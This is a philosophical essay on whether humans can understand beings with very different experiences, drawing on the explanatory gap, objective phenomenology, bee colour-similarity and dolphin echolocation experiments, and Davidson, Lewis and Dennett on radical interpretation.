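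Lewis's madman is the opposite case. He is human, and his brain is sometimes in the same physical state as ours when we are in pain. But in him, moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes this state, and the state turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't mind it and does nothing to avoid it. Lewis thinks he too could be in pain.

Lewis allows for both by saying that a state is pain if it plays the role of pain in the right population. The Martian's full cavities count because, in Martians, injury causes them and they cause avoidance. The madman's brain state counts because it plays that role in humans generally, though not in him. Lewis admits that this leaves out a being who is mad, physically unlike us, and the only one of its kind. He is prepared to say that such a being could not be in pain.

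The two cases show that the physical make-up of a state and the role it plays have to be discovered separately. An engineer could map all of the Martian's plumbing and not know which cavities were involved in pain until somebody pinched him. Whoever pinched him would quickly find out that he was in pain, without knowing that he had any cavities. Similarly, in a real bat, a neuron that responds best to an echo delay of 5.8 milliseconds signals that something is a metre away only because of how sound travels and how the bat uses echoes, which a description of the neuron alone would leave out.

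The Martian is much easier to make sense of than the madman, even though the madman has a human brain. Physical similarity to us is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for us to be able to interpret a being.

Philosophers dispute how often different physical states play the same mental role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, nearly all physicalists who denied that psychology reduces to neuroscience once accepted that different states can play the same role, but that is no longer the case. Still, we can understand how the Martian works whether or not one could exist, and that is enough to separate the two kinds of knowledge.

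### The explanatory gap

A reader could follow every step from a bat's call to the firing of its neurons and still not know why that firing should feel like anything. This is the explanatory gap that Dawkins mentioned. If a being's experience is part of how it is built, then perhaps this kind of science misses the part that matters most.

The philosopher Joseph Levine named the explanatory gap in 1983, and his main example was human pain. If pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, that could explain why injury causes pain and why pain makes us pull away, but it would not explain why the firing hurts. David Chalmers later argued that any account of consciousness in terms of brain processes leaves such a gap, because we can always imagine creatures with the same brain processes and no experience. The creatures in this argument have brains like ours, and the unfeeling robots that Nagel imagined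 behave like people.

Colour is another human example. On a model that the philosopher Paul Churchland has used, an orange object produces fairly low activity in two of the visual system's colour pathways and middling activity in a third that codes for light and dark. A person blind from birth would not learn from these facts what orange looks like. A sighted person knows from having seen orange things, but may be just as puzzled about why that pattern of activity looks orange.

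Some philosophers doubt that the gap is real or permanent. Paul and Patricia Churchland reply to Chalmers that the more we learn about how the brain produces experience, the harder it becomes to imagine the brain processes without the experience. Patricia Churchland adds that a theory need not produce the thing it explains, since nobody becomes pregnant by understanding pregnancy. Allen-Hermanson answers that a person can acquire every concept needed to explain pregnancy without being pregnant, but fully understanding the smell of mint may require a concept that only people who can imagine the smell have.

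Akins replies differently. In the abstract of "A Bat Without Qualities", on Simon Fraser University's *Recent Articles & Abstracts* page, she argues that we have no clear idea of how to separate the felt quality of an experience from what the experience represents. The separation seems easy with a red patch on a white wall. It is harder with a messy office, because we would have to picture how the office looks while taking away everything the picture represents, including the desk, the papers, and all their shapes and colours. If we can't do this, we have little reason to be confident about what a complete science of the bat would leave unexplained. Allen-Hermanson objects that two things might always occur together without one explaining the other. This seems right, so even if felt quality always comes with representation, a science of representation might not fully explain it.

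None of these arguments depends on how much the being resembles us. On the Churchlands' view, learning enough neuroscience could close the gap for bats as well as for humans, while on Chalmers's view the gap stays open for both.

McGinn says in *Bat Science* that we have only a very partial science of bats, because our knowledge of their minds is abstract and structural, whereas we do grasp human experiences. He is right that we know something about human experience that we don't know about a bat's. But we have this knowledge because we are human, not because we have explained the human brain, and people had it long before anyone had heard of neurons. Lacking it for bats limits our acquaintance with their experience, but it doesn't weaken the explanation of how their bodies and brains work.

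Studying a being unlike us is harder in practice when it cannot report what it experiences. Researchers can match people's reports to activity in their brains, but to match a bat's brain activity to its experience, they have to start from what the bat can tell apart.

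## Describing the structure of experiences one cannot have

The differences an animal can detect are evidence of how its senses work, and perhaps of how its experience is organised. Step 3 of the argument is that we cannot understand the constitution of a being whose experience we cannot imagine. If "constitution" means the make-up of the being's experience rather than its body, we cannot settle whether this step is right by learning about neurons, however much we learn.

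Near the end of his 1974 paper, Nagel proposed an objective phenomenology, which would describe experiences to beings who cannot have them. He expected it to leave something out, but suggested that it might be able to describe the structural features of perception. He did not develop the suggestion, and few philosophers took it up. Andrew Y. Lee, who did, argues in *Objective Phenomenology* that people can understand some facts about what even the most alien experience is like.

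### Facts that need no particular senses

Lee calls a fact objective if it can be understood from any point of view (any range of possible experiences), and subjective if understanding it requires a particular one. The fact that water is H2O is objective even though a goat will never understand it, because the goat lacks the intelligence, not some necessary experience. The question is whether any fact about what an experience is like could also be objective, which sounds almost contradictory.

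To understand what an experience is like, a person needs a concept of it. Lee finds four ways to get one. By introspection, someone in pain can attend to the pain and form a concept of it. By abstraction, someone who has seen several red things can form a concept of red in general. By extrapolation, someone might extend a dimension they already know to arrive at a shade of blue they have never seen. By recombination, which puts familiar parts together, someone who has seen red and heard a trumpet, but never both at once, can probably work out what having both would be like.

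All four methods start from something familiar. Introspection and abstraction need an experience the person has had, extrapolation needs a familiar dimension, and recombination needs familiar parts. Even someone who could do all four perfectly could not apply them to a sense that had nothing in common with their own. This helps explain why Nagel could not imagine bat sonar.

A person can understand some facts about an experience without having a concept of that particular experience. These include purely structural facts, which concern only whether something is an experience and how it is organised. For example, one experience may be part of another, or a being's experiences may vary along five dimensions.

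To understand a purely structural fact about experience, a person needs the concept of experience and some formal concepts, such as part, number and distance. Lee argues that both are available from every point of view. Any being with a point of view has some experience, so it has the experiential capacities needed to form the concept of experience, though it may not be intelligent enough to do so. The formal concepts are used in mathematics and physics, which nobody needs a particular sense to understand. A person can also understand a structure without having an experience with that structure, as mathematicians do with spaces of a trillion dimensions.

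The claim about every point of view may be too strong. A being whose whole mental life was one unchanging hum would have experience, but it is hard to see how it could form a general concept of experience with nothing to compare the hum to. Humans have that concept, though, and the argument about alien beings needs only the weaker claim that humans can understand structural facts about experiences they can't have.

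One could object that structural facts are not about what an experience is like. Lee replies that people can learn such facts by attending to their own experience. Someone who notices that their vision is less precise towards the edges has learned something about what seeing is like for them. This example is enough to answer the objection. Lee also compares experience to the physical world. Most of what scientists know about matter concerns its structure, and it would be absurd to conclude that they know hardly any physical facts. This comparison is less convincing, because philosophers usually explain "what it is like" with examples of qualities, such as the look of red, but do not explain "physical" that way.

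Knowing only the structure of a being's experiences can still rule out a great many possibilities about what they are like. Lee imagines an alien species with two kinds of experience, F and G. The F-experiences have exactly the same structure as human colour experiences, while the G-experiences vary along seven dimensions without limit. We would not know the quality of either, but we would know that F-experiences resemble and differ from one another just as colours do, and that G-experiences can vary in more ways than colours can. Lee also expects that we would know nothing but structure only if the creature were inconceivably exotic. We can say, for instance, that some of a bat's experiences are of hunger or fear.

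### Counting dimensions

A quality space is a map in which each experience is a point and the distance between two points represents how different the experiences are. Suppose an alien has a sense that we lack, and we have learned how different three stimuli, A, B and C, seem to it. A and B differ by 1, B and C by 1, and A and C by 2. These distances fit on a line, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2, so one dimension is enough to describe how the three experiences differ.

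If all three distances are 1, the points no longer fit on a line. With A at 0 and B at 1, C would have to be at 0 or 2 to be 1 away from B, and neither position is 1 away from A. The three points fit on a plane, as the corners of a triangle with equal sides.

Suppose a fourth stimulus, D, is also 1 away from each of the others. Only two points on the plane are 1 away from both A and B. One is C, and the other is on the opposite side of the line AB, about 1.73 away from C. D must therefore be above or below the plane, and the four points form a pyramid with a triangular base. So the alien's experiences must vary in at least three ways.

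A reader can follow all of this without any idea of what the alien's sense is like. But the example assumes that distances are straight lines, which is not always true of animals. It also assumes that someone has found out the distances, though the alien can't tell us them.

### The colours of a honeybee

The honeybee is a good test case because only primates have had their colour vision studied in more detail. *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee* (Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel, 2014) reviews the history. In 1914 Karl von Frisch trained bees to find sugar water on a coloured card, then mixed the card in with grey ones, at first in 30 different shades. If the bees had been going by brightness, they should have confused the coloured card with one of the greys, but they did not. In the 1950s Karl Daumer looked for mixtures of coloured lights that bees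 could not tell from a single colour, and concluded that bee colours have three primaries. Later recordings showed that the bee's eye has three types of light receptor, which respond best to ultraviolet, blue and green.

The colours an animal treats as similar are a better guide to the structure of its colour vision than its receptors are, because some animals have receptor types that they don't use for colour.

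Backhaus, Menzel and Kreil, in *Multidimensional Scaling of Color Similarity in Bees*, did this with twelve coloured discs on a large upright plate. They trained each bee by giving it drops of sugar solution at one of the colours. Then they removed the food, rotated the plate so that the bee couldn't rely on position, and let it search among all twelve colours for three minutes at a time. They counted each direct approach, touch or landing as a choice. They trained six or seven bees on each colour.

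The bees often chose the wrong colour, and their mistakes show which colours are similar for them. Suppose bees trained on colour T choose X 84 times for every 16 times they choose Y. A formula based on the bell curve turns 84% into a difference of about 1, so Y is one unit further from T than X is. If the bees choose X and Y equally often, the two colours are equally far from T. The researchers combined such comparisons across all twelve training colours to get ten estimates of each distance, which they averaged to reduce errors.

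But the choices show only the differences between distances, so all the true distances could be larger by the same unknown amount. That amount affects how many dimensions are needed to represent them. Distances of 1, 1 and 2 fit on a line, but adding 1 to each gives 2, 2 and 3, which don't. Backhaus and colleagues estimated the missing amount with one procedure, then used a second that avoids the problem by relying only on the order of the distances by size.

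Next they looked for the smallest number of dimensions that reproduced the distances well, and found that two were enough. A third improved the fit a little, but the researchers could not identify what it represented. They interpreted the first two as hue and saturation, though one could also run from blue to green and the other from ultraviolet to blue-green. Neither was brightness, which is the third dimension of human colour.

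The bees' distances also follow an unusual rule. In human colour space, distance is measured in a straight line, so two colours that are 3 units apart on one dimension and 4 on another are 5 units apart overall. For the bees, adding the two differences worked better, which gives 7. Mathematicians call this the city-block metric, because it is how far a taxi has to drive in a city built on a grid. (Counting only the larger of the two differences worked about as well.) The choice of rule matters because four points on a plane can all be equally far apart in city-block distance, but not in straight-line distance. For example, points half a kilometre north, south, east and west of a crossroads are each a one-kilometre drive from the other three. So researchers can't work out the number of dimensions without also working out how the dimensions combine.

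A map of this kind describes what bees do in one situation. Bees ignore brightness when choosing among food colours, but when flying towards a light they can distinguish intensities that differ by about 13.5%. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues add that bees use colour only for targets that look large enough. They detect smaller ones with the green receptor alone, which can't distinguish colours. A flower may therefore have no colour for a bee at a distance and gain two dimensions of colour as the bee flies closer.

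Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues also warn against assuming that distance in a colour model equals how different two colours look. Most models predict how reliably bees can tell two colours apart. A person with normal colour vision can always tell red from orange and red from green, but red and green look much more different. Backhaus and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing how similar two colours are to a third. But their bees were looking for sugar, and where a bee expects to find it may not depend only on how alike the colours look.

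Researchers can also compare the maps of different species. *How dolphins see the world* (Tomonaga, Uwano and Saito, 2014) compared dolphins, chimpanzees and people using nine simple shapes, including a circle, a triangle and an H. Three dolphins and seven chimpanzees looked at one shape and then had to pick it out from a pair. The researchers used how often the animals confused two shapes as a measure of how similar the animals found them. Twenty people rated how similar the shapes looked. All three species treated the circle as similar to a D, for example. The correlation was 0.67 between dolphins and chimpanzees, 0.47 between chimpanzees and people, and 0.38 between dolphins and people. Tomonaga and colleagues conclude that the three species see the world in similar ways. That seems a little strong for a correlation of 0.38, but the people did a different task with smaller shapes, which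 may have lowered it.

### Objects a dolphin has only heard

Dolphins both see and echolocate, so researchers can test whether a dolphin recognises by sight an object that it has examined only by sonar. A dolphin's sonar doesn't work in air, so it can examine an object held above the water only by sight. Researchers can limit it to sonar by placing the object underwater behind a black panel.

Pack and Herman (1996), in *Dolphins can immediately recognize complex shapes across the senses*, tested whether a dolphin could match shapes between sonar and sight. They used 25 new pairs of shapes and counted only the first two trials with each, so the dolphin had little chance to learn the answers. It chose correctly on 49 of 50 trials when matching from sonar to sight and on 44 of 50 when matching from sight to sonar. Guessing between two shapes would have given about 25 correct answers out of 50.

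Although the pairings were new, the dolphin had met the shapes in an earlier study. *Echoic Object Recognition by the Bottlenose Dolphin* (Harley and DeLong, 2008) reports that performance dropped when the dolphin in this series of studies had no earlier experience of the objects through a single sense. On four unfamiliar pairs, the dolphin did better than chance on only two. So it might have learned which echo goes with which sight, as a person learns which smell goes with a rose.

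Heidi Harley and two colleagues tested this explanation with a dolphin called Toby, using 18 sets of three unfamiliar junk objects. Toby examined one object by sonar and then chose among three by sight, or the other way round. He usually got a fish for choosing the same object again, but in six of the sets the researchers paired two objects arbitrarily. After examining a corkscrew, for example, he got a fish only if he chose a plastic pumpkin, and vice versa.

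On the arbitrary pairs, Toby chose the identical object 498 times out of 672 (74%), although he got nothing for it, and the object that would have earned him a fish only 90 times (13.4%). Guessing would have given 33% for each. If he had only been learning associations, he should have learned these pairs as easily as the identical ones. His unrewarded choices are better evidence than a high score would have been, because they are hard to explain unless he recognised something about the object that was available to both senses.

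It is less clear what he recognised. Pack and Herman think that sonar gives a dolphin a rich spatial representation of an object. Harley and DeLong are more doubtful. A dolphin's sonar beam is only about 10 degrees wide, and the echoes arrive one after another, at perhaps 50 a second, whereas an eye takes in the whole face of an object at once. A dolphin might succeed by noticing a single angle, or one part of the object that returns a stronger echo. It might also use what it has seen to fill in what it hears. Harley and DeLong compare this to holding a glass with a raised pattern that you can't make out by touch until you have seen that it is a bunch of cherries.

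How well a dolphin recognizes a shape by sonar also depends on what the shape is made of. Wei, Hoffmann-Kuhnt and colleagues (2021), in *Possible limitations of dolphin echolocation*, had a dolphin called Ginsan examine shapes by sonar and then find them by sight, keeping the shapes the same but changing the material. He was right 92.7% of the time with air-filled pipes, but only 62.5% with water-filled pipes when choosing between two shapes. With shapes built from foam balls, he scored 58.3%, which was not reliably better than guessing. A computer simulation suggested that the foam balls scattered the sound in all directions, and that most of it passed straight through the water-filled pipes, which to a human eye have the same outline as air-filled ones.

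People have helped researchers work out what dolphins listen for, without anyone having to know what sonar is like for a dolphin. Researchers recorded echoes from objects that a dolphin had tried to distinguish and played them to human listeners, who did as well as the dolphin or better and described the sounds they relied on. The researchers then checked whether the people and the dolphin had confused the same objects, which would suggest that they had used the same features. The dolphin seemed to rely on how the echoes changed as an object turned, not on how loud they were overall.

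These experiments show that some differences a dolphin detects by sonar correspond to differences it detects by sight, which is a structural fact of a kind. But they do not show that a dolphin's sonar experience is arranged like its visual experience. A person can recognise a key by touch after only seeing it, even though they feel its teeth one at a time and see them all at once.

### Experiences with details left out

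In *Low-Res Consciousness*, the philosopher Helen Yetter-Chappell holds that we cannot know the quality of an alien's experience, because we could learn it only by having the experience, and then it would no longer be alien. But she thinks we can discover a lot about what structures experience can have, partly by noticing what our own experience leaves out.

Yetter-Chappell's main claim is that experiences can be "sparse". The thought that a man walks into a bar does not specify how tall he is, and she argues that sensory experiences can leave things open in the same way. One example is colour at the edge of vision. When she looks straight ahead and attends to a lavender water bottle off to one side, it looks coloured, clearly light and clearly not red, but it does not seem to be any particular colour. Blurred vision is not an example, because a printer could reproduce exactly how a blurred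 letter looks.

She could be wrong about her own experience, so she also cites evidence about the eye and brain. The edges of the retina have far fewer colour-detecting cells, and the brain averages the information from the edges more heavily. If the information is coarse and the experience seems coarse, the simplest explanation is that the experience is coarse.

Yetter-Chappell then imagines a philosopher dog. Its sense of smell always tells it where a smell is coming from, so it thinks nobody could smell something without smelling where it is, though humans usually do. A philosopher owl might be equally baffled by human hearing. Barn owls can locate a sound to within 2 or 3 degrees, while a person may hear only that a baby is crying somewhere off to the right. In her view, people make the dog's mistake when they say that no being could see a tree without seeing where it is.

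Yetter-Chappell gets from these cases to much stranger ones with a principle she calls "More of the Same". If an experience can leave something open to some degree, another being's experience could in principle leave it more open. When two sounds are between about 2 and 20 milliseconds apart, people can tell that they are not simultaneous but not which came first. By this principle, another being might hear a whole conversation without hearing the words in any order. It might also see a triangle that is not equilateral, isosceles or scalene. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley thought that a mental image of such a triangle was impossible, and Yetter-Chappell admits that she can't form one either.

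The principle is the weakest part of her case. She says any limit on how much an experience can leave open would be arbitrary, but some limits are not. An angle of a triangle can widen toward 180 degrees but never reach it, because the figure would no longer be a triangle. Similarly, an experience that left a tree's location completely open might no longer be an experience of a tree in space.

The dog and the owl don't depend on the principle, though, and are the more useful cases here. The philosopher dog may never be able to imagine a smell that comes from nowhere in particular, but it could still understand the true statement that smells usually have no direction for humans.

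### From telling apart to experiencing

The animal experiments all measure behaviour, and something can discriminate between stimuli without experiencing anything. Paint shops have machines that match a customer's sample to the nearest paint. Someone could use such a machine's errors to map its colours, as Backhaus and colleagues did for bees, but few people would think the machine sees them.

Lee accepts an explanatory gap for structure as well as quality. Suppose we knew every physical fact about a creature and knew that it was conscious. Its experiences might vary along one dimension and have no parts, or they might vary along ten and have many parts. Lee argues that this knowledge would not logically rule out either possibility, though it might make one more plausible.

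Human perception gives some reason to think that experience can differ from what the sense organs suggest. Each eye has a blind spot with no light-detecting cells. A person with one eye closed gets no information from the open eye's blind spot but does not experience a hole there. As Yetter-Chappell points out, an alien who had studied only the eye might have predicted one. The blind man in Supa's experiment detected obstacles by sound but was convinced that he felt them on his forehead. We know about both mismatches from people's reports of their experience, which we can't get from a bee.

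We can only infer a bee's experience from its behaviour and nervous system, using what we know about how experience relates to both in people. If bees do experience colour, it is reasonable to start by assuming that colours they often confuse look similar to them. Backhaus and colleagues go further, saying that a bee's neural representation of colour is basically similar to our own subjective experience. Their experiment supports a claim about how bees represent colour, but it did not test whether bees experience anything.

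This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how a bee's experience is organised, but less of one for Lee's main argument, which is about what we can understand. We understand the claim that a bee's colour experience has two dimensions, even if we never find out whether it is true. According to Step 3, we could not understand such things at all.

Even if we knew the structure of an experience perfectly, we would not know its quality, because different qualities can have the same structure. The alien's F-experiences are organised exactly like human colours but might otherwise be nothing like them. Human colour space is asymmetrical, which limits how far we could swap colours (one person's red for another's green, for example) without changing the structure. But a completely different set of qualities could still have the same structure. Lee agrees that structure alone cannot fully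 describe an experience, and adds that a list of qualities can't either. Someone who knows only that a painting contains red and blue does not know what it looks like.

So step 3 is right only in the sense that we could not fully understand how an alien experience is constituted, since we could still understand something about it. The part we cannot understand may also matter less for predicting what a being will do. For example, to predict which of two flowers a bee is more likely to mistake for a third, a gardener needs to know how different the three colours are to the bee, but not what any of them looks like to it.

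## What interpretation requires

Beliefs and desires may be harder to work out than a bee's mistakes about colour. Step 4 of the argument, that we could not interpret a being with very different experience, assumes that we would need to know the phenomenal character of that experience to work out the being's beliefs and desires. Davidson, Lewis and Dennett each described how an interpreter could find out what someone believes and wants without knowing any of it beforehand. Their accounts are detailed enough to check whether the interpreter has to know the phenomenal character of that person's experience.

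In a hypothetical case, a being of an unknown species keeps coming back to a grain shed. Whenever the door is shut, the being walks in circles in front of it, pushes at the bottom edge, and makes a sound like "vesh". Nobody knows what senses it has, let alone what they are like for it.

### Working out beliefs and meanings together

Davidson called his version of the task radical interpretation, which means working out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. This is difficult because beliefs and meanings depend on each other. To know what "vesh" means, the interpreter needs to know what the being believes when it says it, but interpreters usually find out what speakers believe by understanding what they say. According to the abstract of Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), the evidence cannot include detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions,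 so the interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the interpreter may use the speaker's behaviour, the surroundings, and the fact that the speaker holds certain sentences true. Using that last fact doesn't presuppose knowing what the sentences mean, because we can often tell that a stranger is sincerely asserting something without knowing what it is.

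The interpreter infers beliefs from this evidence using the principle of charity, which means assuming that the speaker is largely right and reasonable by the interpreter's own standards. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together and that the simplest ones are about whatever in the surroundings causes them. The being says "vesh" in front of shut doors, so the interpreter's first guess is that "vesh" means that the door is shut and that the being believes this when it says it.

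The interpreter then tests her guess. She shuts other doors, and opens this one while the being watches. If the wind blows the door shut when the being isn't looking, she doesn't expect a "vesh", since the being has had no chance to find out. She also empties the shed while the being watches and shuts the door again. If the being walks off in silence, "vesh" may have meant that the food is shut away, and she has to revise both the meaning and the belief. She keeps adjusting one against the other until the being's behaviour as a whole makes sense. She can give up any belief she has ascribed to it, but not charity itself, because she can't begin interpreting without assuming that the being is mostly right about doors and grain.

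The interpreter needs to know that the being can detect a shut door, because otherwise the door could not be causing its belief. But it makes no difference to her whether the being sees the door, hears its echo, or senses it in a way no human does.

### All the physical facts about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more evidence, namely the whole truth about a subject called Karl as a physical system. This includes how Karl moves, what light, sound and chemicals reach him, what every particle in him is doing, his physical history, and what he would do in other circumstances. From this the interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour, while Lewis's may also use facts about what happens inside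 the subject. No real interpreter could have all this evidence, but Lewis imagines one who does in order to ask how far the physical facts about a person settle what that person thinks.

Lewis lists six principles that connect the physical facts with Karl's mind and language. Four are mainly about language, and the other two are a principle of rationalization and his own version of charity. His charity requires that some single way of learning from evidence would lead to roughly our beliefs, given what has happened to us, and to roughly Karl's, given what has happened to him, so Karl need not agree with us. Some single set of basic values should also lead from our beliefs to our desires and from Karl's beliefs to his. The match need only be approximate, because training changes people. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

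Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. Lewis makes this precise with expected utility, which weights the value of each possible result by how likely the agent thinks it is. Suppose Karl is the being at the shed, and it can push the door or leave. The effort of pushing has a value of −1, and leaving has a value of 0. If it values the grain at 10 and thinks the door has a 30% chance of giving way, pushing has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so it should push. If it thought the chance was only 5%, pushing would have an expected utility of 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so it should leave. An interpreter who sees it push can therefore rule out that it thinks the chance is 5%, unless it values the grain at 20 or more.

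This calculation doesn't describe what grain tastes like to the being. Lewis's account describes even the being's evidence about the shed in physical terms, as light, sound or chemicals that reached its body. If experience is physical, a complete physical description already includes it, but none of the six principles uses that part of the description. Chalmers also thinks that the explanatory gap is much wider for consciousness than for beliefs or desires. To cross it, we might need a scientific theory of how physical states give rise to consciousness, in addition to interpretation. So an interpreter could complete Lewis's task and still understand very little about what it is like to be Karl.

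In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because facts about others of the same kind as the being interpreted also matter. An interpreter who meets only one member of an unknown species is therefore at a disadvantage, whatever its experience is like.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's method needs much less evidence than Lewis's. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) begins with the different ways people predict things. A cook who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner relies on physics. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven relies on what it is designed to do, and need not know whether it contains wheels or chips. When neither approach is practical, we can take the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent and predict that it will act to further its desires in light of its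 beliefs.

The interpreter works out the being's beliefs by asking which truths matter to its interests and which of these it could have learned from its experience. She works out its desires by asking what it ought to want. For people, Dennett starts with the desires for survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. The being at the shed ate grain there yesterday, so it should believe there is grain inside, and it should want food. She predicts that it will go in if someone opens the door. She also predicts that if someone carries the sack away in front of it, it will follow the sack and lose interest in the door.

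Her prediction about the sack is the better test, because she hasn't already seen what the being will do. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room. We could correctly predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. An interpreter who said only that the being circles because it wants to circle would likewise be making up a desire to fit behaviour they had already seen.

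According to Dennett, the strategy works on most mammals most of the time, and also on birds, fish and even clams. Ethologists have used it in the field.

### Where experience could come in

All three accounts rely on what a being can detect, what it has had a chance to learn, what it needs and what it does. None includes what any of this is like for the being, but they might tacitly depend on knowledge of phenomenal character in two places.

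Some items on the list of basic desires, such as "absence of pain" and "comfort", seem to refer to experiences. We take it for granted that burns hurt a person or a dog, but with an unknown species the interpreter has to watch what it backs away from and how much food it will give up to stay away. This takes longer, but it is still evidence from behaviour, and she can use it to make predictions even if she can't imagine the feeling. Charity does, however, require some overlap in values. If the being cared about nothing that we care about, the interpreter's first guesses would mostly be wrong, and she might have no good way of improving them. Very different experience might bring very different values, but that would need a separate argument.

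The other place is the content of perception. Chalmers suggests that what a creature perceives may be too rich for language to express. To convey it fully, we might have to give the interpreter the experience itself, such as an experience of redness, or settle for something like a mathematical description. If the being at the shed believes that the grain has a certain smell, we may be unable to say which smell, and so may not fully understand what it believes. We can still make sense of what it does, because we can say that it expects the grain to smell as it did yesterday and predict that it will hesitate if someone has spilled paraffin on the sack.

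### Human differences that went unnoticed

People also differ in what they experience, sometimes without anyone knowing. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke considered the possibility that a violet produces in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Philosophers now call this an inverted spectrum. Locke thought that nobody could discover such a difference, because one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body. Suppose that tomatoes look to Ben the way spinach looks to Ana, and that all his other colours are swapped to match. Ben learned the word "red" from tomatoes and fire engines, as Ana did. He stops at red lights, and when he says that a tomato is ripe because it is red, he means what she would mean. Davidson's interpreter would look for what causes Ben to say "red" and find red things.

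Some philosophers deny that this is possible. They say that if Ben and Ana compare, sort and react to colours in exactly the same way, their experiences don't differ. Human colour space is also asymmetric, which makes a perfect swap hard to arrange. But some real people may come close. In one form of red-green colour blindness, the eye's long-wavelength receptors contain the medium-wavelength pigment, and in another the reverse happens. In 1996 the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin pointed out that, on one genetic model, a few men should inherit both changes, so that their two pigments are swapped. These men would pass ordinary colour tests, and might see red where everyone else sees green.

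Ordinary colour blindness is real, and it changes the structure of experience as well as its quality. The chemist John Dalton did not discover his own until 1792, when he was about 26. He noticed that a geranium that looked sky-blue to him by day looked red by candlelight. His brother saw the same change, but his friends did not. Until then he had thought that people named some colours badly. His friends had understood him well for years without knowing how flowers looked to him. Nobody knew the cause either. Dalton thought that his eyes contained a blue fluid, and researchers did not find that he had lacked the medium-wavelength pigment until 1995, when they tested DNA from his preserved eyes.

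Colour blindness sometimes shows in what people do. A man might put on one green sock and one brown one and insist that they match. It is more charitable to conclude that he can't tell the colours apart and believes they are the same than that he has unusual taste. To reach this conclusion, his partner needs a structural fact about his experience, which she can discover by watching him choose socks, but she doesn't need to know what either colour looks like to him.

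People without mental imagery can also go a long time without knowing that they are unusual. For *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), Francis Galton asked people to think of their breakfast table that morning and describe the picture that came to mind. Many of the scientists replied that they had no such pictures and had thought the "mind's eye" was a figure of speech. *Lives without imagery* (Zeman, Dewar and Della Sala, 2015) named the condition aphantasia and described 21 people who reported having had it all their lives. They had typically realised in their teens or twenties, through reading or conversation, that other people really did see mental images.

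Their families had presumably understood them well all that time, except about mental imagery. When someone says "picture a beach" to a person without imagery, that person thinks of some facts about beaches, and each misunderstands the other without noticing. The same two people will have no trouble agreeing to meet at the beach at noon. So differences in experience can cause misinterpretation, at least when people are talking about experience itself. This is a real but narrow exception to the claim that an interpreter can ignore phenomenal character.

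Other differences are noticed much sooner. Parents of a child born unable to feel pain often find out within the first few years, because the child bites its tongue or touches a hot stove without crying. Pain normally leads people to avoid injury, so its absence has visible effects, whereas a swap between red and green may have none. The parents can still interpret the child's behavior. They understand that it left its hand on the stove because it didn't know its hand was burning.

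All these people have human bodies and human needs, and they grew up among people who talked to them. An inverted spectrum also preserves the whole structure of colour experience. The human cases are therefore good evidence that some differences in experience don't impair interpretation, but they can't establish this for every difference.

### Predicting well and being right

An interpretation can predict well and still be wrong about what the being thinks. Perhaps the being at the shed has no interest in grain, and circles by the door because warm air comes out under it. Whether it wants food or warmth, it will come back on cold mornings and go in when the door opens. To find out which it wants, the interpreter has to block the draught or move the grain.

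Philosophers disagree about whether an interpretation needs more than this kind of success to be true. Dennett holds that if we can predict a thing's behaviour reliably and abundantly by taking the intentional stance, it really has beliefs, namely those that the most predictive interpretation assigns to it. On his view, even a clam that stays shut until it is "convinced" that the danger has passed has beliefs to a small degree. In *Real Patterns*, he compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which are real because they are useful in science, even though nobody can find one by cutting an object open. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost, which is of no use to anyone.

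Many people would reply that it can be useful to talk as if a thermostat wants the room to be warm, even if it doesn't want anything. But even if only a conscious being can have beliefs, as some think, an interpreter would need to know only that the being has experience of some kind, not what that experience is like.

One can also predict a being perfectly without interpreting it. Dennett takes up an objection from Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the particles involved. Watching a stockbroker order 500 shares, they would foresee each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But Dennett argues that they would miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Suppose a woman answers the phone and asks her husband to bring home a bottle of wine. A human who overhears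 this can predict that a car will arrive with a bottle in it. A Martian could predict this only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, so the human's success without those calculations would look like magic to it.

### When several interpretations fit

Sometimes more than one interpretation fits all the evidence. The being at the shed pushes the door if it values the grain at 10 and thinks its chance of getting in is 30%. It does the same if it values the grain at 5 and thinks its chance is 60%, because the value multiplied by the chance is 3 in both cases. An interpreter can separate the two by leaving the door open and putting the grain up a steep ramp that takes 7 units of effort to climb. The being will climb if it values the grain at 10, but not if it values it at 5.

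Other differences never show up in behaviour. If we double every number on the being's scale of value, so that the grain is worth 20 and pushing is worth −2, the being will make the same choices. Davidson compared indeterminacy of interpretation to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the two scales assign different numbers to the same temperature but capture the same overall pattern, which is what matters.

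W. V. O. Quine, Davidson's teacher, thought indeterminacy went much further. In his example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit runs past, a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai", and a translator writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing at more rabbits will not help her choose between these translations. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, even for someone who has all the evidence.

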